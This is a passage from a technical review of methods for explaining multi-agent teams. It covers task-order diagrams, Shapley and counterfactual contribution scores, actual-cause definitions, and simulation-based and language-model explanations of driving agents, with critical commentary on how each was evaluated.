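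In a team of robots, joint tasks can establish the order of events, as messages would. Boggess and colleagues assume that all agents working on a joint task complete it at the same moment. So if two robots rescue a victim together, everything either robot did before the rescue happened before everything either did after it. If two robots share no task, even indirectly through other robots, the order of one robot's tasks relative to the other's is completely undetermined.

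Lamport also interprets "happened before" as "could have affected". This fits robots less well, because they can affect each other by changing the building. If one robot clears an obstacle and another later drives through the gap to a fire, their lists share no task, so the lists don't show which task came first, even though the first made the second possible. Recording when the second robot first saw the gap would establish the order.

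Clocks would settle the order of events in most of the other cases. Lamport notes that real clocks never keep perfect time, but rough agreement is enough for tasks that are minutes apart. Boggess and colleagues tested their method in simulated grid worlds, where the simulator could presumably have supplied the true order, so the uncertainty about order in their experiments comes from an assumption about what information the explanation program is allowed to use.

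### From four task lists to one diagram

Suppose four agents leave these lists:

| Agent | Completed tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, C, D |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | C, E |

In a rescue mission, A might be removing an obstacle, B fighting a fire and C rescuing a victim. The program creates an empty start node and then adds one list at a time:

1. For agent 1, it creates a node for A with an arrow from the start, and a node for B with an arrow from A.
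2. For agent 2, it finds that A already has a node and adds agent 2 to its label. It then creates C with an arrow from A, and D with an arrow from C.
3. For agent 3, it adds the agent to B's label. B is the first task on this list, so it draws an arrow from the start to B.
4. For agent 4, it adds the agent to C's label, draws an arrow from the start to C, and creates E with an arrow from C.

This gives seven arrows, two of which are redundant. The arrow from the start to B adds nothing, because the route through A already puts B after the start, and the same is true of the arrow from the start to C. The program removes every arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary, which leaves five:

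start → A, A → B, A → C, C → D, C → E

The result is a Hasse diagram, the standard way to draw a partial order. It shows that agents 1 and 3 did B together and that agents 2 and 4 did C together. It also shows that A came before agent 4's first task, which can't be inferred from agent 4's list alone. The order of B relative to C, D and E is unknown. Eight complete orders of the five tasks fit the diagram, and B comes before C in two of them.

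The program puts all tasks with the same name in one node. If agents 1 and 3 had fought the same fire an hour apart, the diagram would wrongly show them working together. If two agents had each done B and C separately, in opposite orders, the arrows would form a loop.

For large teams, Boggess and colleagues suggest including only the agents or tasks the user is interested in, such as nearby robots. But leaving out an agent also removes the links it provides. Without agent 2, nothing connects A to C, and agent 4 seems to have done C alone.

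### What the theorem guarantees

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete. "Correct" means that if we follow any path along the arrows and cross out the tasks a given agent didn't do, the remaining tasks are in the order that agent did them. "Complete" means that for every agent, at least one path contains its whole list of tasks. For agent 4, that path is start → A → C → E.

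The theorem guarantees that the diagram reproduces the agents' lists from a single episode, meaning one run of the team from start to finish. The team may act differently in the next episode. The theorem also doesn't prove that the tasks have to happen in the order the arrows show. The paper says an arrow means that one task "must precede" another, but the diagram includes an arrow from A to B whenever agent 1 happens to do A first.

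To describe what a team usually does, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. That didn't work for their largest rescue team, because each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram. They point out that these diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. But this doesn't show that the episodes were similar, because two diagrams with the same number of arrows can put the tasks in opposite orders.

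### How "must" and "may" enter the answer

The paper's example of a "when" question is "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" The answer is that agents 2 and 4 must each complete C, and A must be completed. B "may" also need to be completed. The four lists above could lead to this answer.

Someone who knows the domain first chooses the relevant predicates, as in the method that Boggess and colleagues developed in 2022 for centrally controlled teams. Here the predicates are "agent 2 completes C", "agent 4 completes C", "A is complete" and "B is complete". The program then goes through the diagrams from many episodes and finds the node where agents 2 and 4 do C. For every other node, it checks whether a path leads from that node to C or from C to that node. In the example episode, A, D and E pass this check but B doesn't, so the program records "B is complete" as uncertain for that episode.

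Next, the program turns the nodes into rows of ones and zeros. It counts uncertain predicates as true, so that it doesn't miss a possible requirement:

| Node | Agent 2 completes C | Agent 4 completes C | A complete | B complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (uncertain) |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then separates the target row from the others. If it treats combinations that never occurred as non-targets, the single target row can't merge with anything and all four conditions stay. The sentence template uses "must" for the certain conditions and "may" for the uncertain one.

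The table leaves out D and E. On every path to them, agents 2 and 4 have already completed C, so their rows would look much like the target row. The published procedure doesn't specify how the program tells these rows apart.

Two of the three "must" conditions repeat the question, so only A is new information. Its "must" means that A came first every time agents 2 and 4 did C in the program's data. If they do C in another episode without A coming first, and B is again uncertain, the two target rows differ only in A, so they merge and A drops out of the answer. More episodes can therefore remove accidental conditions, but only if the team's behaviour varies, so the "must" stays if the team always does A first out of habit.

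"May" covers two doubts. The lists don't show whether B came before C, and even if it did, C might not have needed it. A clock could resolve the first. Resolving the second would take an experiment, such as preventing the team from doing B and seeing whether agents 2 and 4 still complete C.

For a "why not" question, the program reverses the comparison, as the 2022 method does. If the user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete C when only A is complete, the answer is that B may need to be completed first, because B was complete in the recorded cases where C was completed.

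To answer "What do the agents do after task C?", the program presents the tasks that an arrow from C leads to directly as certain, and those with no known order relative to C as possible. With the lists above, it answers that after C, the agents complete D and E and may complete B.

But the program pools these tasks over all episodes, so a task counts as certain if it came directly after C in just one of them. For a team of nine foragers with nine tasks, the "what" answer listed all eight other tasks as certain to follow, probably because each came next in some episode. A user who took the answer as a forecast of the next few minutes would be misled.

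### Eight nodes against 534

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on rescue, foraging, warehouse and pressure-plate teams. They trained the agents with two algorithms, one that shares information between agents during training and one that trains each agent independently. The largest teams had nine agents, and the longest list of tasks was 19, for four warehouse robots. These are the results for the largest team of each kind, trained with the first algorithm:

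| Team | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in baseline graphs | Conditions in a "when" answer | Conditions in baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 rescue robots, 7 tasks | 8 | 534 | 9 certain, 2 uncertain | 54 |
| 9 foragers, 9 tasks | 10 | 723 | 13 certain, 11 uncertain | 104 |
| 4 warehouse robots, 19 tasks | 20 | 1,274 | 0 certain, 153 uncertain | 267 |
| 7 pressure-plate agents, 6 tasks | 7 | 265 | 8 certain, 3 uncertain | 20 |

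Independent training didn't converge for the larger foraging and warehouse teams, so the researchers used smaller teams for those tasks. The diagrams were again much smaller than the baseline graphs. Producing the summaries for 100 episodes took less than a second with either method, and so did answering a "when" question.

No earlier method summarised separately acting agents, so the researchers built a baseline from CAPS, which draws a graph of one agent's abstract states. They made a graph for each agent and put the graphs side by side. For a baseline that answers questions in words, they applied Hayes and Shah's single-agent method to each graph and combined the results. Neither baseline was designed to show cooperation.

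The size comparison is also uneven, because a Hasse diagram covers one episode and the baseline graphs cover 100. A diagram has one node for each task plus the start, so seven tasks give eight nodes. Drawing all 100 different rescue diagrams would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534.

The baseline graphs could probably have been smaller too. For every team, the number of nodes exceeds the number of arrows by the number of agents. The nine rescue robots, for example, have 534 nodes and 525 arrows. So each agent's graph is a tree, in which paths split but never rejoin. There would be fewer nodes if histories that led to the same set of completed tasks shared a node, as they could in a graph of abstract states.

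The Hasse diagram's main advantage over separate graphs is that it directly shows users which agents worked together and which tasks came first across different agents' lists.

### An answer made only of "may"

In the warehouse, all 153 conditions in the "when" answer were uncertain. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots' highly asynchronous behaviour, and the size of the diagrams supports that explanation. The diagrams average 19 arrows for 20 nodes, the smallest number possible, so each task has only one arrow leading to it. A joint task that two robots reached after doing separate tasks would normally have two.

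The robots therefore probably worked side by side without cooperating, and each diagram was little more than four separate lists. If the robots completed 5, 5, 5 and 4 tasks, about 3 billion orderings of all 19 tasks would be consistent with the diagram.

A user can't act on an answer that lists 153 conditions that "may" matter. This warehouse has only 76 robot-task pairs, so the count presumably includes some conditions more than once. A more useful answer would be: "The robots seem to work independently, and their logs don't show the order of tasks done by different robots." The program could detect this case from the diagrams, because no path would connect one robot's tasks to another's.

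In a summary of her doctoral research, Boggess acknowledged that answers about agents that act separately may be redundant and long enough to burden users. She planned to use a language model to condense the answers, while guarding against changes to crucial information. The November 2025 paper still lists language models as future work.

### What readers could work out

In a study of the summaries, twenty people each answered six questions with the new summaries and six with the baseline. The questions included which robots are most likely to complete a task and whether one task must always come before another. On average, people got 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. The average improvement was about as large as the standard deviation of individual improvements (d = 0.96). With so few people, the true average improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6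 to 1.7 questions.

For each of the three most frequent plans in 100 episodes, the participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order. They didn't see Hasse diagrams, so the study is evidence that the information in the diagrams helps, but it doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams.

The baseline may also have misled people. It highlighted each robot's most probable sequence of tasks, but the researchers note that these sequences together may not be the most probable combination for the team.

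Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. Before giving their ratings, they learned how many questions they had answered correctly, so the ratings may partly reflect their scores.

In the second study, 21 people read explanations about a team of four robots with four tasks. With each method, they answered two "when", two "why not" and two "what" questions. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types, and the effects were very large:

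| Type of question | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| When | 2.16 |
| Why not | 2.96 |
| What | 2.69 |

With only two questions of each type, effects this large mean that almost everyone improved by a similar amount. Answering the questions probably required information that the baseline explanations didn't provide. In a sample "what" question, participants had to select all the tasks that could occur after robot 2 checks the stairs. The new explanation listed two tasks that would come next and one that might, so people could answer by copying the list. The baseline explanations never listed tasks that only might come next, so someone who relied on one would have missed them.

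Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven scales. For completeness and trust, everyone who rated the two methods differently rated the new one higher. The extra conditions didn't slow people down. But the new explanations also covered cooperation and left out many irrelevant conditions, so the study doesn't show whether "may" itself helps. Testing that would require comparing the same explanations with and without the uncertain conditions.

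### Summaries that a team can carry out

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unknown order by assuming a shared clock. It records what all the agents do at each step, groups similar episodes and divides them into short time windows. For each window, it keeps only the actions that at least two agents take. For four tanks in a StarCraft II exercise, this produces a short script in which the tanks move away from the enemy, spread out, advance, and then all fire at one enemy after another.

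Wai and colleagues tested the script by having the tanks follow it. The tanks won 93.2% of their games, compared with 93.7% under the original policy. Without the step in which the tanks spread out, the win rate fell to 19.8%. This test is stronger than the one Boggess and colleagues ran on their summaries, because it shows that the script contains what the team needs to win.

However, a fixed script works only if the game unfolds in much the same way each time, and Wai and colleagues say this exercise has little randomness. The script also includes no conditions for any action, so it can't be used to answer a "when" question about a situation that hasn't come up. In the rescue team, the rule about two agents would remove the aerial robot's work on the fire, which it does alone. Thirty-one people gave the explanations median ratings of about 4 out of 5 for clarity, but the study didn't test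 what they understood.

### Required order or habit?

A single Hasse diagram can't distinguish an order that the task requires from one that the agents happened to follow. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by comparing many successful runs of language-model agents doing routine jobs, such as setting up a cloud server. They assume that one hidden partial order underlies all the runs and estimate how probable each possible requirement is.

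In their example, the agent first creates a private network. It can then create either a subnet or a security group, and the server needs both. Under the model, an agent usually chooses among the tasks whose requirements are complete and prefers those that make more later tasks possible. In the simplest setting, each task's weight is one plus the number of later tasks that depend on it. Two later tasks depend on the security group and one on the subnet, so the weights are 3 and 2, and the model gives the security group a 60% chance of coming first. If either order were allowed, the security group would come first in five straight runs about 8% of the time, and in ten straight runs about 0.6% of the time. A longer streak therefore makes it more likely that the order is required.

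When Li and colleagues don't know the true order, they keep any requirement with a probability of at least one third, because a missing requirement can make the work fail, while an unnecessary one only slows it down. In tests on cloud and scientific workflows, their method recovered the true requirements more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

It can't be applied directly to the rescue robots because it needs each run as a single complete sequence, and the robots have only separate lists. It also needs independent tasks to occur in both orders across runs. Li and colleagues get this variety by using several language models, but a single trained team may always do the tasks in the same order.

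## Which agent made the difference?

A list of completed tasks can show that the aerial robot and a ground robot rescued the victim together, but not how much each robot contributed. An engineer deciding which robot to repair or retrain first may need to know that. Several methods score each agent by comparing what the team achieves with and without it, so the score depends on how the method defines the agent's absence.

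### Dividing up a rescue

The best-known score of this kind is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players who cooperate. It is the average amount that an agent adds when it joins a group of other agents:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include agent i. The number of agents is n, the size of the group is |S|, and v(S) is what the group achieves by itself. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S arrive before agent i, if all the agents arrive in a random order.

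Suppose a rescue is worth 10 points and takes the aerial robot and either ground robot. The three robots can arrive in six orders, and in each order one robot makes the rescue possible and adds all 10 points:

| Order of arrival | Robot that makes the rescue possible |
|---|---|
| aerial, ground 1, ground 2 | ground 1 |
| aerial, ground 2, ground 1 | ground 2 |
| ground 1, aerial, ground 2 | aerial |
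| ground 2, aerial, ground 1 | aerial |
| ground 1, ground 2, aerial | aerial |
| ground 2, ground 1, aerial | aerial |

The aerial robot's Shapley value is therefore two thirds of the rescue, or 6.67 points, and each ground robot's is one sixth, or 1.67 points. The ground robots get less because each can replace the other.

Shapley values add up to what the whole team achieves, and agents that contribute equally get equal scores. Once we know what every group of agents achieves, only one set of Shapley values is possible. This avoids a problem with the sums of individual scores that some teams learn during training, where points can move from one agent to another without changing the total.

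### What does the missing robot do?

Most simulators can't remove a robot during a mission, so something else has to choose its actions. Then v(S) is the result when the robots in S follow their learned policies and stand-ins control the rest.

Suppose the stand-in acts at random and happens to do its part in half of all missions. If the aerial robot is the first to arrive, it raises the chance of a rescue from 37.5% to 75%, because at least one of two random ground robots helps in 75% of missions. If it arrives second or third, it raises the chance from 50% to 100%. The average gain is 45.8 percentage points, worth 4.58 of the 10 points. Here are the scores for three kinds of stand-in:

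| What a missing robot does | Aerial robot | Each ground robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 6.67 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Acts at random | 4.58 | 0.83 | 6.25 |
| Follows an equally good backup policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team is the same in all three rows and always rescues the victim. Like the foil in a why-question, the stand-in determines what the score compares the robot with. Standing still is a sensible choice if an engineer wants to know how much a breakdown would hurt the team. A backup policy is better for finding out whether a robot's latest training was worth the effort.

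### Finding an idle agent

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) replaced missing agents in trained teams with ones that did nothing, acted at random, or copied the actions of a randomly chosen agent still in the group. Exact Shapley values require the result for every possible group, and each additional agent doubles the number of groups. The researchers therefore estimated each agent's value from pairs of simulated episodes, one with a random group that included the agent and one with the same group without it. With 1,000 pairs per agent, the estimates for a team of five took about 10 hours on a six-core processor.

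The program has to draw the groups with the right probabilities. If it picks every possible group equally often, the aerial robot makes the rescue possible in three groups out of four and each ground robot in one out of four. Their scores would be 7.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 12.5 points, although the rescue is worth only 10. The paper describes its groups only as random subsets.

In one test, three predators chased a faster prey. When all the predators had the same speed, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average, and predators that caught the prey more often had higher values. The researchers then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The fastest got the highest score and the slowest scored close to zero.

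In another test, six agents picked apples from trees that stop producing if the agents strip them bare. One agent's score was close to zero. Replays showed it wandering without picking anything and sometimes running into the edge of the map. When the researchers removed it completely, the team still earned about 450 points. This is good evidence for the method, because the score led to a correct prediction about the team.

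The size of the scores was much less certain. They differed by 73.1 points on average depending on whether the missing agent's stand-in did nothing or copied a teammate. The team's 450 points come to 75 per agent, about the same as this difference. Heuillet and colleagues prefer a stand-in that does nothing, because moving ones collide with things and strip trees.

### Scoring each step

Calculating exact Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents took about two hours in tests by Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*. Their cheaper measure, Agent Importance, considers only the full team with one agent idle:

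Importance of agent i = average over all steps of (rᵗ − rᵗ₋ᵢ)

Here rᵗ is the team's reward at step t, and rᵗ₋ᵢ is the reward the team would have received if agent i had done nothing at that step. The program makes one copy of the simulated environment per agent to calculate rᵗ₋ᵢ, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of agents.

In foraging and warehouse tasks, the scores correlated strongly with Shapley values and with the rewards each agent had earned individually, which the simulator recorded but the agents never saw. When the researchers gave three foragers fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the scores ranked them correctly.

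The rescue shows where this measure can mislead. If both ground robots are next to the victim, the team loses 10 points when the aerial robot is idle, but nothing when one ground robot is idle, because the other can help. The aerial robot therefore scores 10 and each ground robot scores 0, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the team could do without both ground robots. The measure also counts only the reward from the same step, so a robot that clears an obstacle gets no credit for the fire that another robot can reach ten moves later.

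Mahjoub and colleagues used the scores to investigate why one training algorithm, MAA2C, beat another, MAPPO, at foraging, when they had expected the opposite. The agents' importance scores were more equal under MAA2C. Foragers get new random strengths in every episode, so a good team should rely on all of them about equally over time. This plausibly explains MAA2C's advantage, but the scores were compared on just one task. Equal scores are also not always a good sign. In a simulated battle modelled on StarCraft, the best policy has some marines die early. Their scores are low because they can't contribute for the rest of the battle, but the plan depends on them.

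In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) account for later consequences by training a second set of agents, called "masking agents". At every step, each masking agent decides whether to replace one team member's action with a random one. Masking agents are rewarded for keeping the team's total reward close to its usual level, with a small bonus for every action they replace. The team members whose actions they rarely replace are the important ones at that moment. The method needs access only to what each agent observes and does, not to the team's networks.

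The researchers tested their method on seven tasks from StarCraft, football and a simple navigation simulator. At each step they randomised the action of the agent ranked most important, and compared the change in reward with the change from doing the same to an agent picked at random. The agents their method chose had the largest effect in every task, 11% to 118% larger than those chosen by three other methods. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, the other methods did little or no better than picking an agent at random.

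The rankings also helped repair a team. In a football counterattack, the researchers replaced the top-ranked player's actions with ones that had worked in similar situations. This raised the average reward by 1.44, compared with at most 0.07 when another method chose the player. Of 36 people who watched replays with the important agents marked, 75% thought this method's choices matched their intuition better. This is weaker evidence, because an explanation can match intuition and still be wrong about the agents.

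The bonus for replacing actions may make the scores misleading when agents are interchangeable. In the rescue, the masking agents would do best by randomising one ground robot and leaving the other alone, so one would look important and the other useless. Boggess and colleagues also object that contribution scores like these do not cover cooperation between agents with decentralised policies. That objection seems too harsh on the masking method, which works with agents that act on their own observations. But a user can't learn from a ground robot's high score that the robot matters because the aerial robot needs a partner.

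### Help and interference

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, tries to measure whether agents help or hinder one another. The system learns a causal model from recorded runs and simulates what would have happened if one agent had acted at random. It can adjust the resulting scores to Shapley values, and it puts the results into sentences. It also calculates a synergy index:

Synergy index = (team − sum) / max(team, sum)

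"Team" is the outcome when every agent follows its own policy. To compute "sum", the system has one agent at a time follow its policy while the rest act at random, then adds up the outcomes.

Weinberg tested MACIE in four small environments with two or three agents each, over 90 episodes in total. The analysis took 3.2 seconds. In a grid world where two agents had to reach their goals, the more skilled agent scored 5.33 and the other scored 4.87. The agents followed preset greedy rules rather than learned policies, and there was no user study.

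When outcomes are negative, a positive synergy index means that a team did worse than the sum of its members' contributions. This was the case for a navigation task and for traffic lights, where Weinberg interprets the positive index as successful teamwork. The navigation team's outcome was −73.4 and its index was 0.461, which the formula gives only if the sum is about −50.3. The team therefore did worse than the sum, but a user would read in the system's templated answer that it had done better. The individual scores support the conclusion that these teams did badly, since all six agents in the two environments scored below zero, meaning that random actions would have done better.

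The index has a different problem in the fourth environment, where two predators hunted prey. Their outcome was exactly zero, so the index is −1 for any positive sum, whether 0.1 or 100. The paper takes the −1 as a sign of severe interference, but it doesn't measure how severe the interference was.

### Who caused it this time?

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values, which are averages over many episodes, can't explain a single episode or action. The two ground robots would have equal scores even if only the second one took part in yesterday's rescue.

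Answering a question about one particular event requires finding its actual causes, the actions that were critical to what happened. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) show in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* how this test and a well-known alternative can go wrong when agents react to each other.

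One of their examples has two agents, a bodyguard and an assassin. The bodyguard puts an antidote into the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees this and poisons the other drink. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. On this occasion the bodyguard chose the water, the assassin chose the wine, and the victim died. We can change one choice at a time:

| Change | Antidote | Poison | Victim |
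|---|---|---|---|
| None | water | wine | dies |
| Assassin chooses the water | water | water | lives |
| Bodyguard chooses the wine and the assassin reacts | wine | water | dies |
| Bodyguard chooses the wine and the assassin's choice stays fixed | wine | wine | lives |

The but-for test correctly counts the assassin's choice as a cause but not the bodyguard's, because the assassin would have reacted if the bodyguard had chosen differently. A definition by Halpern and Pearl lets us hold other actions fixed at what they actually were, as in the last row, so it also counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, even though the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

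The but-for test fails in another example, where an assassin poisons the victim's water on a first visit and would have poisoned it on a second visit if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing what the assassin does on both visits. The test therefore counts the assassin's not poisoning the water on the second visit as part of the cause of death, which is absurd.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both examples. It starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to change. An action in that set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. In the first example, changing the assassin's choice is enough, so the bodyguard is not part of the cause. In the second, without the first poisoning, the assassin would have found clean water on the second visit instead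 of poisoned water. The second action is therefore a background condition, and only the first poisoning is the cause.

The distinction also affects how much responsibility an agent gets. A formula by Chockler and Halpern divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the number of actions that would have to change, including background conditions. An assassin who would have tried again gets a responsibility of 1/2, while one with no backup plan gets 1. The new formula leaves out background conditions that are the agent's own actions, so both assassins get 1, and an agent can't reduce its responsibility by being more determined to do harm.

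In a card game with 12 actions in total, these corrections changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. Most games had at least 13 actual causes, too many to list in an answer to a user. Finding them also takes a lot of computation. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) try to reduce it with a tree search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. The definitions assume that the causal model is completely known, including how chance influenced the episode, which is rarely true outside a simulator.

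### Effects through another agent

Sometimes an action makes a difference only because someone else reacts to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates this kind of effect from the rest. Its main example is also the sepsis case, in which the clinician can override the AI's suggestions.

Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the clinician accepted it, and the patient got worse. A simulation shows that the patient would have recovered if the AI had suggested treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have rejected E and given a third treatment, H, which works. The method compares three simulated worlds:

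| World | If the clinician would override E | If the clinician would accept E |
|---|---|---|
| The AI suggests E | patient gets H and recovers | patient gets E and recovers |
| The AI suggests C, as it did | patient gets C and gets worse | patient gets C and gets worse |
| The AI suggests C, but the clinician acts as in the first world | patient gets H and recovers | patient gets C and gets worse |

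The effect through the clinician is the difference between the last two worlds. It accounts for the whole recovery if the clinician would override E, and for none of it otherwise. An engineer who knew only that suggesting E leads to recovery might retrain the AI to suggest it. But if the clinician would override E, the patient would recover only because the clinician rejected that suggestion.

In the third world, over several steps, the AI keeps to the suggestions it actually made, while the clinician acts as if the AI had suggested E and then responded to what followed. This is why the method needs three worlds instead of two.

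The researchers simulated treatments that failed and looked for single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, almost 40% of the alternative AI actions they found had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician. The average effect fell as trust rose, which makes sense because a trusting clinician overrides the AI less often. The 40% applies only to actions picked for their large total effect, so it doesn't measure how often a typical suggestion works this way.

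Data alone can't determine what would have happened to the same patient with the same luck, so the method assumes that chance moves each variable in a consistent direction along a known order. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this with six simulated agents whose true effects they knew. Small errors in the agents' policies reduced the accuracy of the estimates only a little, but assuming the wrong order could reduce it a lot.

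### Contribution, blame and opposed goals

A low score may not reflect how well an agent chose its actions. The slowest predator contributed almost nothing because the researchers had set its speed to 0.2. Weinberg argues that causal attribution is necessary for moral or legal responsibility but not sufficient, because intent, context and human oversight matter too. Chockler and Halpern similarly distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed. If a faulty sensor told the loading robot that the belt was empty, the robot's action might still be an actual cause of a collision, but an engineer should replace the sensor before retraining the robot.

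Contribution scores also require an agreed result to divide among the agents. Heuillet and colleagues limit their method to cooperative teams. The StarCraft and football tests included opponents, but the scores measured only contributions to the team's reward. In a two-player game where one player wins exactly what the other loses, the combined reward is always zero, so Shapley values calculated from it would be zero for both players.

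We can identify actual causes even when agents don't share a goal, because actual causes explain an event, not a reward. The assassin and the bodyguard wanted opposite things, but we can still use the definition to explain clearly why the victim died. We can also score agents with different goals if we calculate the scores separately for each person or agent affected. In the taxi that Bob and Alice share, dropping Alice off first would then count against the system in Bob's travel-time scores and in its favour in Alice's.

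## Can users ask in their own words?

Hayes and Shah's system can answer "When do you drive?" because the question fits one of its templates, but it can't answer a worker who asks for the same information with "What makes you set off?" Researchers have tried two solutions. One simulates the scene again with changes to see what made the difference, so the program only has to identify which action the user means. The other uses a language model to turn an ordinary question into a request that an explanation method can handle, or to answer the question directly.

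### One lane change, from question to answer

A self-driving car is approaching a junction and intends to go straight across. Another car, vehicle 1, cuts in front of it and slows down. The passenger sees on a screen that the self-driving car plans to move into the left lane, and asks why. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this scene to demonstrate CEMA, a method with four steps:

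1. A person converts the question into a fixed format, which includes the type of question ("why", "what" or "what if"), the vehicle, the tense and the action.
2. The program winds the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
3. It simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued. In each run it draws goals and routes for the other vehicles at random, favouring the likely ones, and the self-driving car plans its own response.
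4. It records whether the car changed lanes in each run, what the other vehicles did, and how the car scored on travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching its destination.

The program finds the purpose of the lane change by comparing the car's average scores in runs with and without it. If the trip takes 20 seconds on average with a lane change and 26 without, and the other scores hardly differ, the program answers that changing lanes will get the car to its goal sooner.

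If the passenger asks why that is faster, the explanation has to come from how the other vehicles behave. The program starts these runs one manoeuvre earlier, so that vehicle 1's behaviour can vary more. It describes each run with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us". Then it fits a logistic regression, a formula that weights these features to predict whether the car changes lanes. The program bases its answer on the features with the largest weights, and here it answers that vehicle 1 will be slower. If the passenger asks why again, it answers that vehicle 1 will brake and turn right. The passenger can also ask what would have happened if vehicle 1 had not cut in, and the program answers that the car would have gone straight on.

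Comparing averages is a method from randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment. Here the car chooses its own lane in every run. If it mostly stays in its lane when vehicle 1 keeps up its speed, the runs without a lane change will include many fast trips, and changing lanes will look less useful than it is. The weights have a similar weakness. If vehicle 1 brakes only when it is about to turn, the formula can't separate the braking from the upcoming turn, just as the warehouse log couldn't separate the person from the warning lamp. Forcing the car to take each lane in otherwise identical runs would avoid the problem with the averages.

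The method's answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four traffic scenes that Gyevnar and colleagues tried. When they increased the number of vehicles in the lane-change scene to 20, which produced 180 candidate features, the method still found the same main causes. With as few as five simulated runs, the results were less certain but the causes were still right.

The researchers also had 54 people explain the car's behaviour in their own words, then asked 200 others to rate the best of these explanations alongside CEMA's. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, not a significant difference. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. People who had read the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than people who had not, but they had read both kinds, so CEMA's may not be the reason.

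Gyevnar and colleagues left the language problem for later and had a person code every question by hand. Their car also ran a planning program rather than a policy learned by reinforcement. CEMA only needs a simulator that can rerun the scene with the agents' decision rules, so it should also work with trained policies, but these tests don't show how well.

### Letting a language model choose the tests

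*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* describes AXIS, the successor to CEMA, which accepts questions in plain English. A language model receives the question, a description of the scene and four simulator commands, which let it remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle do something else at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, a program converts the result to text and the language model drafts an explanation. The model can then issue another command or stop. It is limited to ten rounds and stopped after about five on average.

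One of the test scenes is the lane change, with the question "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" One language model, DeepSeek-R1, cited two tests in its answer. When the simulator prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre, the self-driving car stayed in its lane. When the simulator removed vehicle 1, the car again had nothing to avoid. These tests are better evidence than a correlation across 100 runs because each one deliberately changes one thing.

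The researchers tried AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes, with up to three questions about each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the answers for correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's. It also used them to predict a car's next action from four options:

| Language model | Correctness, no simulator | Correctness, AXIS | Actions predicted, no simulator | Actions predicted, AXIS |
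|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 59% | 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers counted only AXIS's best-scoring draft from all the rounds, while a language model without the simulator had a single attempt. The best of five drafts will usually beat a single one even if the simulations add nothing. A passenger also couldn't pick the best draft this way, because they have no expert's answer to compare the drafts with. Comparing only the final answers would have been fairer.

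AXIS made the predictions worse for three of the five models. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement amounts to three more correct predictions. Claude predicted 53% of actions correctly with no explanation, but only 27% with the explanations Llama produced without the simulator. If this holds up in a larger test, an explanation based only on the language model's reading of the scene can be worse than none.

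The language model doesn't always use its simulations well. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its whole explanation on that result. AXIS doesn't check the final answer against the stored simulations, although a program could check a claim like "without vehicle 1, the car would have stayed in its lane" by looking up the run.

### When the likely reason is the wrong one

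A language model can give a plausible explanation for almost any action, because it has learned from text what people and robots usually do and why. It is therefore good at guessing the reasons of an agent that behaves as expected, but its guess can sound right and still be wrong when the agent has learned something odd.

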